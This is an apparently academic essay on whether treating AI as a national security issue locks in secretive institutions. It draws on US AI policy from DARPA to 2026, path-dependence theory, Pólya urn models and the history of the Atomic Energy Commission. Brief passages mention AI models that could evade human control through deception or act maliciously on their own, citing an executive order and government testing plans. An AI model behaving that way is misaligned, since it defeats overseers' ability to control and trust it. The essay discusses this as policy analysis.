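DARPA's framing of AI did not stick, and anyone who thinks that the first frame does has to explain why. The most likely explanation is that DARPA presented AI as a useful tool in a contest with rivals, not as a danger that the state had to control, and that its programme gave no agency authority over AI research outside it. Military funding alone does not amount to securitization, because it does not require anyone to accept exceptional measures.

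When the Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in October 2016, AI's military role was one topic among many. Officials had held public workshops on law, safety and the economy. They wanted existing regulators to adapt their rules to AI, with transport regulators handling driverless cars, for example. They also discussed fairness, jobs and autonomous weapons, and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little impact on current policy. In Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's terms, this is mostly normal politics, with some attention to risk.

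Greg Allen and Taniel Chan took a very different view in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), a study for the head of the American intelligence agencies' research arm. They expected AI to transform national security, and they predicted that governments would consider extraordinary measures like those of the first decades of nuclear weapons. But they recommended that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies set up AI safety organisations. So from the beginning, at least some people who saw AI as a security matter wanted to work on its failures.

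In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In its final report, in March 2021, the Commission warned that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era, and treated China as the main rival. The first Trump administration framed AI as a security issue less consistently. Trump's 2019 order on AI included a plan to protect the American advantage, but his December 2020 order on the government's own use of AI was mostly about making that use trustworthy.

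The Biden administration created the threat-based frame's most important policy instrument. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them, citing China's military modernisation as a main reason. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the United States must maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. The controls govern who may buy hardware, but they do not require American developers to find out anything about how their own models behave.

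A year later the same administration issued Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. It dealt with consumer protection, civil rights and jobs as well as weapons. Developers of the largest models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs and the results of their safety tests. The order's definition of the most worrying models included those that could evade human control through deception, which is an alignment failure. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that such reporting duties are ordinary in aviation and pharmaceuticals and don't require securitization. The order's language was mostly about risk, but Biden had no AI statute to rely on, so he imposed the reporting duty through the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence.

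Biden mixed the frames further in his national security memorandum of 24 October 2024. He told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to protect American AI from foreign spies. He also made the AI Safety Institute, a new civilian body in the Commerce Department, the main point of contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. The NSA would run classified tests for cyber risks, and the Energy Department would run them for nuclear risks. The institute would test, among other things, whether a model could act maliciously on its own. This counts against the lock-in argument's second premise, that problems defined as security matters go to security bodies, because a national security document gave a civilian body a leading role.

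The arrangement did not last long. Trump rescinded the 2023 order in January 2025. That June, a few months after Britain had given its own institute a security name, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess the AI systems of foreign adversaries. Lutnick's main objection was to regulation itself, whichever frame people used to defend it. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, so the changes do not show that security had pushed out safety.

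The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, is mostly about building AI faster and selling it abroad. It also calls for research on interpreting and controlling AI systems, and for the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Research on control bears directly on alignment, but the plan does not require any developer to do this research or act on the results.

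### What 25 texts can show

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tried to measure the difference between threat and risk language in American discussion of AI. They collected 25 texts from government bodies, technical organisations and the press, and labelled passages with 30 codes such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". They took the initial codes from securitization theory and added others after a first round of analysis. They counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

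The Commission's report focused more on militarization, and the 2023 executive order more on regulation. "Militarization" accounted for 10.67% of all codings in the report and 1.60% in the order, while "regulation" accounted for 3.34% and 20.32%. Similarly, across all 25 texts, writing about regulating AI tended to discuss risks rather than threats. The code "risk" appeared about three times as often as "threat" overall, but more than nine times as often alongside "regulation" (66 times against 7). The two authors suggest that an institution's structure and mandate influence which language it uses.

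It is not clear which of the Commission's reports they coded. They cite the interim report of November 2019, but they count 696 references to China, which would be about seven per page in a report of roughly a hundred pages. That count is far more plausible for the final report of 2021, which has more than 750 pages. If they coded the final report, the contrast with the executive order still holds, but it doesn't show how the Commission talked about AI at the start of its work.

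The two documents also differ in year, author and purpose. One advises Congress and the president on defence, while the other instructs federal agencies and so would be expected to mention regulation more. The codes may also reflect a text's subject instead of its frame. The text with the most "militarization", at 43.7% of codings, is a Congressional Research Service briefing on AI and national security, written to explain military AI to legislators, not to alarm them about it.

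The corpus is also too small to show how common each frame was. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells chose government reports that explicitly discussed national security, technological risks or emerging threats, which leaves out most documents that treat AI as an ordinary commercial matter. Even so, two of the 25 used neither threat nor risk language. They don't report testing whether a second person would code the passages the same way, and they compare the Commission and the order using percentages without giving the totals. They submitted the article in November 2024, so it doesn't cover the second Trump administration.

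They also consider whether party explains the difference. Most of the threat-based texts date from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's, but they call the evidence inconclusive. The chip controls count against a purely partisan explanation, because a Democratic administration imposed them on a named rival. The study is reasonable evidence that both frames were in use in Washington at about the same time, but much weaker evidence of why.

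### Does the frame describe a race or create one?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who founded an AI investment firm, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government will inevitably take charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, because military power will depend on it. He wants the United States to stay well ahead of China. His best argument for this is that a country with a lead of one or two years could spend six months of it making its systems safe at the most dangerous moment, which would be impossible with a lead of only one or two months.

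This assumes that a government would be willing to use its lead to slow down. Critics on AI safety forums doubt that a government convinced it was in a race would do so, even with no competitor close behind. They also draw on Sears. By one critic's count, Aschenbrenner mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times, and he presents China rather than the technology as the main danger. On this view, he is helping to persuade people that they need a national security project as well as predicting one. Others on these forums reply that cooperation with China may be impossible, and that security officials may be the only people who can get safety measures past a hostile administration.

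In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt (the former chair of the Commission) and Wang (2025) also call superintelligence "inescapably a matter of national security", but they reject a race to build it first. They argue that if one state builds superintelligence and controls it, its rivals are at its mercy, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Either way, rivals have good reason to sabotage the project first, by hacking it or, in the extreme, by attacking its data centres. Since every state knows this, none dares to bid openly for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the AI powers.

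Hendrycks and his co-authors count loss of control as a threat to national security, alongside rival states and terrorists, so a security frame can include alignment. They also explain why a race would be bad for alignment. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk that an atomic test would ignite the atmosphere at three in a million. In an AI race, officials who think that losing to a rival is as bad as extinction might accept a risk above 10% of losing control of an AI system. Sabotage might discourage another country's reckless project, but it would not reveal whether the saboteur's own models were misaligned.

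A week after they published, Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, objected to the word "inescapably". He describes how such predictions could come true simply because people make them. When well-known figures say that the security establishment is about to take over AI, companies and policy organisations prepare by rewriting their proposals in the language of security. Money and draft policies follow, and soon hardly anyone asks whether the change is a good idea. Leicht adds that many of the people making the prediction would gain if it came true. Leading AI companies could use exclusive government ties to keep out competitors, defence contractors could win more work, and safety advocates could get a hearing from Republicans who would never regulate a commercial product.

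Leicht had some evidence that the takeover was not yet happening. In early 2025 the Pentagon had no visible large project to build advanced AI. When Trump presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks. Private investors were already paying for faster progress, so the government had much less reason to step in than it had with the atomic bomb. The internet and the personal computer also mattered enormously to national power, yet they stayed mostly in private hands. Leicht admits that an external shock could change this, and that he might be wrong about how much AI matters to national security.

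The motives he lists don't show whether the predictions were true, because people often benefit from saying true things. Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay and the 2025 *Superintelligence Strategy* may have sped up the trend, but they can't have started it, because Allen and Chan, the Commission and the chip controls all came earlier. The DARPA programme is a better precedent for Leicht's worry. Its supporters won funding by pointing to a Japanese project that ended in the early 1990s without the breakthroughs Americans had feared.

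To show that the frame was creating the race, we would need cases in which officials acted on talk of a race before AI itself gave them a reason to. Such cases are hard to identify because predictions of a race became more prominent as the models became more capable. By June 2026, when Trump set up the review of frontier models, officials had heard for two years that AI was a security matter, and the models had also become much better at hacking. Officials may well have paid attention when they did because of the models' capabilities, even if the frame may have shaped what they chose to test for.

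### One early frame or several?

Before any binding federal rules governed how frontier models behave, federal officials had presented AI as a military tool, an ordinary matter for existing regulators, a contest with China and a source of diffuse risk. The Biden administration used the China and diffuse-risk frames within thirteen months of each other, then combined them in a single memorandum. The first frame, DARPA's, mostly lapsed with the programme, so this record doesn't fit a simple version of the lock-in argument, in which the first frame prevails.

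However, the measures that went with these frames fared very differently. The chip controls outlasted the administration that imposed them, although Trump later loosened some of them. The duty to report on large training runs ended with the 2023 order. Political support explains this difference better than legal basis does, since both measures were executive actions under statutes that Congress had passed with national security in mind. Politicians in both parties wanted to hold back China, but far fewer Republicans wanted to put duties on American developers. The export controls also had an established licensing office behind them, whereas the reporting duty was barely a year old. By the end of 2025 the measure tied to the threat-based frame had proved more durable, but with only two measures to compare, it is hard to say how much the frame contributed.

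## What lock-in means and how to recognise it

An arrangement is locked in when it persists because earlier choices made it hard to abandon, even if the original reasons for it have lapsed. The lock-in argument would predict that the chip controls survived a change of administration, but they might also have lasted because they worked, because both parties still wanted them, or because nobody had got round to removing them. Calling an arrangement locked in is therefore a claim about why it has lasted, and its age is poor evidence for that claim.

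### Why things last

Railway gauge is a clear case of lock-in. Puffert's *Path Dependence* traces the standard gauge to the British engineer George Stephenson, who had worked on coal tramways near Newcastle with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart and kept that width for his railways. More than half of the world's railway routes now use it, although engineers have usually favoured broader track. The gauge has outlasted all of the original equipment because a railway almost never replaces its track and wheels at the same time, so each new part has to fit the old ones. A line that changed gauge on its own could also no longer exchange trains with its neighbours.

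Mere persistence is different from lock-in. A firm may keep an obsolete machine because it has already paid for it, but the firm can choose again once the machine wears out.

A good choice can last too. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, gives the example of the car engine. Electric cars at first outsold petrol cars, and both became cheaper to make as sales grew, which favoured the early leader. Petrol still won because most Americans lived in the countryside, where petrol was far easier to supply than electricity. Page thinks petrol would win almost every time if we could rerun history.

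Finally, an arrangement may last because enough people would choose it again today. This is probably at least part of why the chip controls have lasted, since they have support in both parties. But an arrangement sometimes produces its own support, as when a programme creates jobs and the people who hold them defend it. Support is an alternative explanation to lock-in only if people would want the arrangement even if it had never existed.

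### Increasing returns

Economists explain cases like the railway gauge by increasing returns, meaning that an option becomes more attractive as more people choose it. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Nobody prefers left or right, but each driver does better on the side most others use. Once one side gets well ahead, everyone joins it, and something as small as a dog running into the road may have decided which side got ahead.

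The same thing can happen when people do have preferences. In an example Puffert adapts from Arthur, some buyers get 10 from technology A and 8 from technology B, and others get the reverse. Everyone gets 1 extra for every ten people who have already bought the same technology. Once A is more than 20 buyers ahead, even those who prefer B do better with A, so every later buyer chooses A. The winner can also be worse for everybody. Suppose the first buyer gets 10 from A and only 4 from B, but B improves three times as fast. If everyone chose B, buyers would be better off after the first few dozen purchases, but no single buyer has a reason to go first.

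Path dependence is the wider term, and people often use it to mean only that history matters. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, restricts it to processes with increasing returns, in which each step makes it harder to turn back. He takes from Arthur four conditions that produce increasing returns: high set-up costs, learning, coordination and expectations. All four could apply to an agency that builds a classified test for AI models. The first test is expensive, and later ones are cheaper. The staff get better at running it. Companies adapt their paperwork to its format, which makes another agency's format a nuisance. And companies that expect the agency to stay in charge hire people who know how to deal with it, which helps it stay in charge. Leicht's worry about self-fulfilling predictions concerns expectations of this kind.

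The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that costly mistakes should rarely last. Anyone who can foresee that an alternative will be better has a reason to bring it about, for example by buying the rights to it, selling it below cost at first and raising the price later. If nobody finds this worthwhile, perhaps switching costs more than it gains. Pierson replies that little of this applies to politics. An agency that performs badly doesn't lose customers to a competitor, and its poor performance is often hard to detect. Politicians who make a switch bear the burden now, while their successors get the benefits. When an adviser asked David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, to deal with the long-term finances of Social Security, he declined to spend political capital on a problem that "some other guy" would face in 2010.

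The reply is convincing about incentives, but Pierson's evidence for how strong the effect is in politics is weaker. He cites research by Theda Skocpol on American voluntary associations that at some point enrolled more than about 1% of the population. Of 40 founded before 1900, ten were still above that mark a century or more later. Pierson counts this as strong evidence of self-reinforcement. It shows that some organisations last a long time, but not why, and the other thirty fell below the mark.

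### An urn with two colours

A simple model shows how much an early lead can matter. An urn starts with one "security" ball and one "safety" ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same kind, and repeats this indefinitely. Each ball stands for something that makes the next decision more likely to go the same way, such as a trained official or a rule that companies have learned to follow.

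This model is called Pólya's urn. The share of security balls always settles, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. More generally, *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the distribution of the long-run share for any starting point. If the urn holds *a* security balls and *b* safety balls, this is a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, so the expected long-run share is *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is the current share.

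Suppose the first three draws are all security, which happens in a quarter of runs (½ × ⅔ × ¾). The urn then holds four security balls and one safety ball, so the expected long-run share of security is 0.8. With these numbers, the chance that the share ends below *x* is *x*⁴, so it ends below one half with probability (½)⁴, or 1 in 16. Now suppose someone who favours safety adds ten safety balls, either straight away or after the urn has grown to 40 security balls and 10 safety balls.

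| Security to safety | Expected long-run security share | Chance that security ends below half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1, at the start | 1/2 | 1 in 2 |
| 4 to 1, after three security draws | 4/5 | 1 in 16 |
| 4 to 11, if ten safety balls come now | 4/15 | 97% |
| 40 to 10, after more draws | 4/5 | about 1 in 200,000 |
| 40 to 20, if ten safety balls come only then | 2/3 | about 1 in 230 |

The early intervention reverses the likely result, while the late one barely changes it. Starting from 40 security balls and 10 safety balls, it would take a hundred added safety balls instead of ten to bring security's expected share down to 4/15. Security's expected final share was the same before both interventions, so the difference comes entirely from how many balls had already accumulated.

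The model, however, gives no special weight to whatever came first. Page points out that only the number of balls of each colour matters, not their order. Two security draws followed by a safety draw leave the same urn as the same draws in reverse. The urn therefore supports a claim about accumulated commitments rather than the simpler claim that the first frame wins. In these terms, DARPA's 1983 programme came first but added few balls.

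The results also depend heavily on the rule for adding balls. If the chance of drawing a colour rises with the square of its number of balls, a four-to-one majority gives odds of sixteen to one on the next draw. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) explains that with reinforcement this strong, one colour eventually takes every draw. But if each draw also adds even a few balls of the opposite colour, the shares can even out. Pemantle describes an urn in which each draw adds, say, 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one of the other, and the share of each colour tends to one half whatever the start. In policy terms, if every gain for security officials provokes some reaction in favour of safety, no early lead is permanent, though the lead would outlast any government if the reaction were as weak as one in a thousand.

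Page also describes an urn in which each new ball disappears after a fixed number of rounds. This may be the best model of policy by executive order, since a new president can cancel a predecessor's orders. A statute is more like the original urn, because it stays in force until somebody removes it.

### Planners and critical junctures

Urn models leave out the people in politics who want a particular result and can deliberately change the odds. Capoccia and Kelemen make this point in *The Study of Critical Junctures* about Arthur's imagined island, where drivers drift into using one side of the road. In much of Europe, by contrast, governments and conquest decided the side. Paris introduced a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread the French practice to Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Germany and elsewhere.

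Governments can also repeal a statute or order everyone to switch at once. Pierson mentions Britain's move to metric measures, which a market could hardly have achieved. He regards it as an easy case because the main difficulty was getting people to switch at the same time, and the switch itself was a small burden. Planning can also make lock-in worse. The political scientist Terry Moe argues that people who create an agency expect their opponents to win power one day, so they design it to be hard for anyone to control, including themselves.

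For Capoccia and Kelemen, a critical juncture is a fairly short period in which decisions are much more likely than usual to affect what happens later. The usual constraints loosen, powerful people have more options, and what they choose then limits their successors. A juncture must be short compared with the effects that follow it, so a decade may be a critical juncture for something that lasts a century but not for something that happens a year later. As of December 2026, Trump's order on frontier models is only six months old, so it is too early to say whether June 2026 was a critical juncture for American AI policy.

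A juncture can end without any change. If officials seriously considered moving AI testing to a different agency but left it where it was, that would be a near miss. A study that leaves out near misses and includes only cases where an arrangement took hold will make lock-in look more common than it is. Capoccia's research on Europe between the wars covers both democracies that survived a crisis and those that collapsed.

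### What holds a security arrangement in place

Pierson gives general reasons to expect lock-in in politics, but doesn't measure how strongly each applies in security agencies. A claim that lock-in has occurred in a particular case needs evidence of at least one of the following.

**Statutes and committees.** Repealing an American statute takes both houses of Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both houses if the president vetoes the repeal. A law can therefore survive long after it has lost the support it would need to pass. The committee that oversees it also has a reason to keep it, because repeal would reduce the committee's authority. Under a sunset clause, the law lapses unless Congress renews it, so those who want to keep it must win a new vote. Other committees can also gradually gain jurisdiction by holding hearings. An executive order lacks these protections, since a president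 can revoke it alone.

Budgets and staff can create lock-in. An agency that hires fifty people to test models for hacking ability still has them the following year, whereas a civilian office that wanted to test for deception would have to recruit from scratch. Congress could in principle reverse this in any annual budget, but ending a programme angers the people who lose out, while declining to start one rarely does. The simplest remedy is to fund a second team before changing the first, or to move the staff along with the task. The agency also loses its head start if its experts leave for better-paid jobs in AI companies.

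**Security clearances.** An outsider needs a government agency or one of its contractors to sponsor their application for a clearance, so the people already inside largely decide who may join them. Those who get in also acquire knowledge that is useful only inside. An agency can weaken this effect by clearing independent scientists, but they couldn't then publish what they had seen. Keeping more of the work unclassified lets in people whom no agency would have thought to invite.

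Critics can't show that a classified test misses misaligned models if they know neither what it measures nor which models passed. Pierson argues that where power is most unequal, open conflict often dies out because the weaker side sees no point in it. If so, a lack of complaints about a classified review isn't evidence that it works well. Publishing the methods while keeping dangerous results secret would help, as would giving access to an inspector from outside the agency. A visible accident could also force disclosure, but only after the harm had happened.

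This is probably the most durable of the mechanisms, because it also protects the others. Legislators who wanted to move a budget or repeal a law would need evidence that the arrangement was failing, and the people with the most to lose from a change would control that evidence.

Contractors that serve a security agency invest in secure buildings and employees with security clearances, and they will want a return on that investment. The economist Douglass North, whom Pierson cites, remarked that if institutions reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates. Contractors have less reason to resist a change if they can earn as much from the new arrangement, for example by running tests for deception. They may also face stronger opponents if companies that sell to the public lose more from security rules than contractors gain.

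**Court precedent.** In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the official accident report. The Supreme Court let the government withhold the report as a military secret without looking at it. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and gave no details of the secret equipment on board. The government could rely on the same ruling to withhold an account of how a military AI system failed. Page notes that precedent biases later decisions without determining them. A later Supreme Court can overrule *Reynolds*, and Congress can limit its effect by statute, but either would have to take up the question first.

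### Three tests

The definition of lock-in suggests a test of reasons, a test of costs and a test by comparison:

1. Did the arrangement outlast its first reason?
2. Did earlier choices raise the cost of the alternatives?
3. Did a comparable case without the frame go otherwise?

American health insurance shows how these tests work. During the Second World War, wage controls stopped firms from competing for workers with higher pay but not from offering benefits, so many began to offer health insurance. Page, drawing on the political scientist Jacob Hacker, describes how unions and employees came to expect it and how a health system developed that catered to firms rather than individuals. The insurance outlasted the wage controls, so the arrangement passes the test of reasons. It also passes the test of costs, because individuals who wanted to buy their own insurance faced a system built for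 firms. The comparison with other countries is harder to interpret. Britain and Canada ended up with public systems, but they also have parliamentary governments, in which a majority can pass a large reform more easily. The difference may owe as much to that as to wartime wage controls.

Lock-in of a security frame needs to be assessed separately for venues, actors and instruments. Capoccia and Kelemen point out that a critical juncture for one institution need not be one for another, even when the two are closely connected. A civilian agency might take over a classified test and keep running it as before, which would change the venue but not the instrument. Or an intelligence agency might keep its authority but start admitting outside researchers.

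| | Venues | Actors | Instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Does the same body still decide, although the threat that brought it in has faded? | Do outsiders still have no part, although the secrets are now public? | Does the rule still apply, although rivals already have the technology? |
| Costs | Would another body need a new statute, new staff or access to closed records? | Would newcomers need clearances or skills that only insiders can get? | Have companies and agencies built their procedures around it? |
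| Comparison | Did a civilian body take charge where there was no security frame? | Did independent experts take part there? | Did that government choose a different tool? |

An arrangement counts as locked in only if it has outlasted its original reason and would be hard to leave. If it has outlasted that reason but would be easy to leave, habit or present-day support is a better explanation. If it would be hard to leave but the original reason still holds, nobody can yet tell whether it would survive without that reason. Comparing countries tests whether the security frame caused the lock-in. If countries that treated a technology as an ordinary safety problem ended up with regulators that are just as secretive and hard to change, the arrangement may still be locked in, but the security frame didn't cause it.

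### Could the evidence ever count against lock-in?

A sceptic can object that no history could refute a claim of lock-in. Proponents can attribute an arrangement's survival to the costs of leaving it, and its fall to a shock that overcame those costs. Pierson is open to this charge when he writes that path dependence allows only "bounded change" until something erodes or swamps the mechanisms behind it. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* makes a related complaint, that research on critical junctures lacks a theory of causality, so it is hard to know what people are claiming when they call an event a critical juncture.

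The objection is right about claims people make only after the fact. It is much weaker against someone who names the mechanism beforehand and says what would undo it. If classification keeps outsiders from influencing a review, then publishing the methods and results should give them more influence within a few years. If it doesn't, classification was not the obstacle. The review was never locked in, however long it had lasted, if a new president ended it with a signature and companies and agencies adjusted within months.

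Officials can still evade the test of reasons, because national security is a very flexible reason. A control set up against one adversary can later be justified by another, so the original reason never seems to lapse. The best safeguard is to take the reason from the documents that created the arrangement and hold later officials to it. A new justification doesn't prove lock-in, since the new threat may be real, but somebody then has to ask whether officials would build the same arrangement today to deal with that threat.

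The lack of good comparisons is a more serious difficulty. Pierson concedes that arguments of this kind have many variables and few cases. Governments have considered only a handful of technologies both very useful and a danger to national survival, and these differ in cost, how easily they spread and who developed them. A single comparison can therefore count against the claim that a security frame always leads to lock-in, but it can't show how often that happens.

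## Nuclear energy: a security monopoly that half broke

Nuclear energy is the closest thing to an experimental test of the lock-in argument. In 1946 Congress put bombs and reactors under one agency, one committee and one rule of secrecy. Reactors later became mainly an energy business, while bombs remained a security matter. Because both started under the same institutions, we can learn more about the security frame by comparing them than by comparing two unrelated technologies.

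### How Congress built the monopoly

Members of Congress knew that the way they described atomic energy would affect who controlled it. In October 1945 the Truman administration backed a War Department bill, known as May-Johnson after its sponsors, that would have given the military a large role in controlling atomic energy. The House sent the bill to its Committee on Military Affairs. Senators objected to doing the same because it would suggest that atomic energy "is to be used only as a war instrument" (Davis, 2004, *9/11 Commission Recommendations*). The Senate instead set up a special committee under Brien McMahon, a freshman senator, who wrote a rival bill for a civilian agency. Truman privately stopped supporting May-Johnson, partly because it limited his power to dismiss the people in charge, and signed McMahon's bill on 1 August 1946.

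The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission, with five civilian members, and gave it the wartime bomb factories and laboratories. The Act also created a category of secrets called "restricted data", which covered the design of weapons, the production of fissile material and the use of that material for power. Other information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but restricted data was what lawyers call "born secret", meaning that it was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even outside government, until the Commission chose to release it.

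Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house, to oversee the Commission. Every bill on atomic energy went to the committee, and the Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". It was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could write legislation. When the House and Senate passed different versions of one of its bills, the committee's own members met to settle the differences.

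The committee also knew things that the rest of Congress did not. Davis writes that Stuart Symington served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out after joining the Joint Committee in 1971. According to a 1974 White House file in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, many members of Congress felt inadequately informed about nuclear matters.

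The Commission was a civilian agency, so McMahon's victory counts against the premise that security problems go to security bodies. But its overseers judged it mostly as a weapons maker. In 1949 the Joint Committee cleared the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, of "incredible mismanagement". According to Time, the majority praised him for balancing "security by achievement" with "security by concealment", and pointed to the improved weapons stockpile. A civilian agency can do a security agency's job, so what the agency has to achieve matters as well as who runs it.

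The growth of the Joint Committee's power looks more like a steady accumulation of commitments than the result of a single founding decision. Davis describes the committee as fairly passive until late 1949. In 1951 it gained a say over exchanges of atomic data with other countries, in 1954 the power to classify its own information, and after that control over more and more of the Commission's spending.

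### One body with three jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own and run nuclear reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was now expected to license and regulate these companies and help the industry grow, while deciding what the public could know about nuclear power and still making bombs. According to an official history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which succeeded the AEC as regulator, weapons and commercial promotion took up most of the AEC's attention and resources.

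The Enrico Fermi reactor near Detroit showed how these jobs could conflict. In 1956 the Commission's expert advisers said they lacked the evidence to be sure it would be safe. The Commission let construction begin anyway and withheld their report. Labour unions sued, and in 1961 the Supreme Court sided with the Commission. The reactor partially melted down in 1966, though without a dangerous release of radiation.

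Members of the Joint Committee were angry about the withheld report too. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required the Commission to publish its advisers' reports on reactors and hold a public hearing before licensing a plant. The act also limited what the industry would have to pay after an accident. Its supporters wanted to promote nuclear power, but their opponents later used the hearings against them.

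For a time, the people inside the monopoly mostly agreed with one another. James Ramey was the Joint Committee's executive director before President Kennedy nominated him to the Commission in 1962, according to Power Magazine. *The peculiar politics of nuclear power* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1982) calls the two bodies' relationship symbiotic and says they made many basic decisions behind closed doors.

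The Commission was also slow to look for safety problems. A reactor's emergency cooling system, one of the plant's most important safety features, is supposed to flood the core with water if the normal coolant escapes. The Federation of American Scientists (1975) complained that the Commission had been extremely slow to test such systems by experiment and had never completed a test. It relied on computer models instead.

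### How the civilian half opened

The political scientists Baumgartner and Jones write that Americans in 1955 expected "atoms for peace" to produce electricity "too cheap to meter", but two decades later were just as convinced that nuclear power was dangerous. Their counts of magazine articles show coverage turning from mostly favourable to mostly hostile around the end of the 1960s, about ten years before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Their counts of congressional hearings show the issue spreading from the Joint Committee to many other committees. Cohen and Lichter also report in *Nuclear Power Decision Makers Speak* that hearings multiplied as public opinion soured.

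However, polls do not support the claim about what Americans believed. Just before Three Mile Island, in March 1979, about 60% of the public supported building nuclear plants and about 30% opposed it. Opinion split roughly evenly right after the accident. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* cites a later poll in which supporters again outnumbered opponents, though by less than before the accident. Congress had already broken up the Commission and the Joint Committee by March 1979. Journalists, activists and legislators had turned against the monopoly while most of the public still supported nuclear plants. How an issue looks to people who can take it to another venue may therefore matter more than how it looks to voters.

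The courts were one such venue. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), opponents of two reactors on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which had come into force the year before and required every federal agency to weigh environmental harm before major decisions. The Commission's rules let its licensing boards ignore such harm unless somebody raised it at a hearing. A federal appeals court said that this made "a mockery" of the act and ordered the Commission to weigh the harm itself. Reactor licensing almost stopped for about a year and a half while the Commission rewrote its rules.

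The opponents described the problem as environmental harm, which gave a court authority over it. The judges only had to interpret a statute that Congress had written without atomic energy particularly in mind. They did not have to decide whether reactors were safe or see any secret information.

State governments had less room to regulate nuclear power. *Anti-Nuclear Protest in America* (Williams) describes campaigners who put moratoria on state ballots and intervened in federal licensing hearings. But the Atomic Energy Act left radiation safety to the federal government. California worked around this in 1976 by barring new reactors until there was an approved way to dispose of their waste, and defending the ban on economic grounds. The Supreme Court upheld the ban on those grounds in 1983, adding that a state could not have imposed it for radiation safety. In 1979 a Nevada legislative committee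 could only consider a resolution asking Congress to halt construction until plants were safer.

In October 1974 President Ford signed a law that abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing of civilian reactors, and a separate energy agency took over research, promotion and weapons production. Critics had long argued that the same agency should not both promote and regulate an industry, but their pressure was only part of the reason for the split. After the oil embargo of 1973, the White House also wanted an agency devoted to developing energy.

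The same month, the House gave its Interior Committee oversight of non-military nuclear energy only. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the Joint Committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry", and Congress abolished the Joint Committee in August 1977. Several committees divided its civilian work, and the armed services committees took over its military work.

### The half that stayed closed

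The nuclear weapons plants did not get an outside safety regulator when they changed hands in 1974, or when the new Department of Energy took them over in 1977. The department continued to make weapons material, set its own safety rules and judge whether its contractors followed them.

Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb and much of the Cold War arsenal. Between 1944 and 1972 it released around 740,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air. The Three Mile Island accident released about 15 curies. Nearby residents heard about the accident the same day, though early reports were confused. People near Hanford did not learn the scale of its releases until 1986, when the Department of Energy gave in to requests from residents and journalists and published 19,000 pages of records.

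Self-regulation explains only part of the difference. It explains the forty years of silence better than it explains the releases themselves, because most of the iodine escaped by 1947, when the Army had only just handed Hanford over to the Commission and the plant had no effective filters. A federal study of people who had grown up nearby later found no sign that thyroid disease increased with their estimated dose.

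Some of this silence had a military reason. In December 1949 the Hanford plant deliberately released several thousand curies of radioactive iodine in one night, probably to practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants from their emissions. If American scientists could estimate Soviet production that way, Soviet scientists could do the same with Hanford's figures. But this was a poor reason to keep the 1940s figures secret into the 1980s.

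At Rocky Flats, near Denver, contractors made the plutonium cores of nuclear bombs. Plutonium caught fire there in 1957 and 1969. In June 1989, agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant, which another part of the federal government owned, to look for evidence of environmental crimes. Prosecutors won a guilty plea from the contractor, Rockwell, in 1992, and the company paid an $18.5 million fine that no safety regulator had the power to impose.

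Congress had created an outside safety body for such plants, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, only the year before the raid. The board can investigate the plants and publish recommendations, which the energy secretary has to answer. But it can't license a plant or fine anyone, and the secretary may reject its advice.

| | Civilian reactors | Weapons plants |
|---|---|---|
| Judge of safety after 1946 | Atomic Energy Commission | Atomic Energy Commission |
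| First separate federal safety body | Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1974 | Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 1988 |
| Time since the 1946 Act | 28 years | 42 years |
| Powers of that body | Can refuse or suspend a licence and impose fines | Can only recommend |
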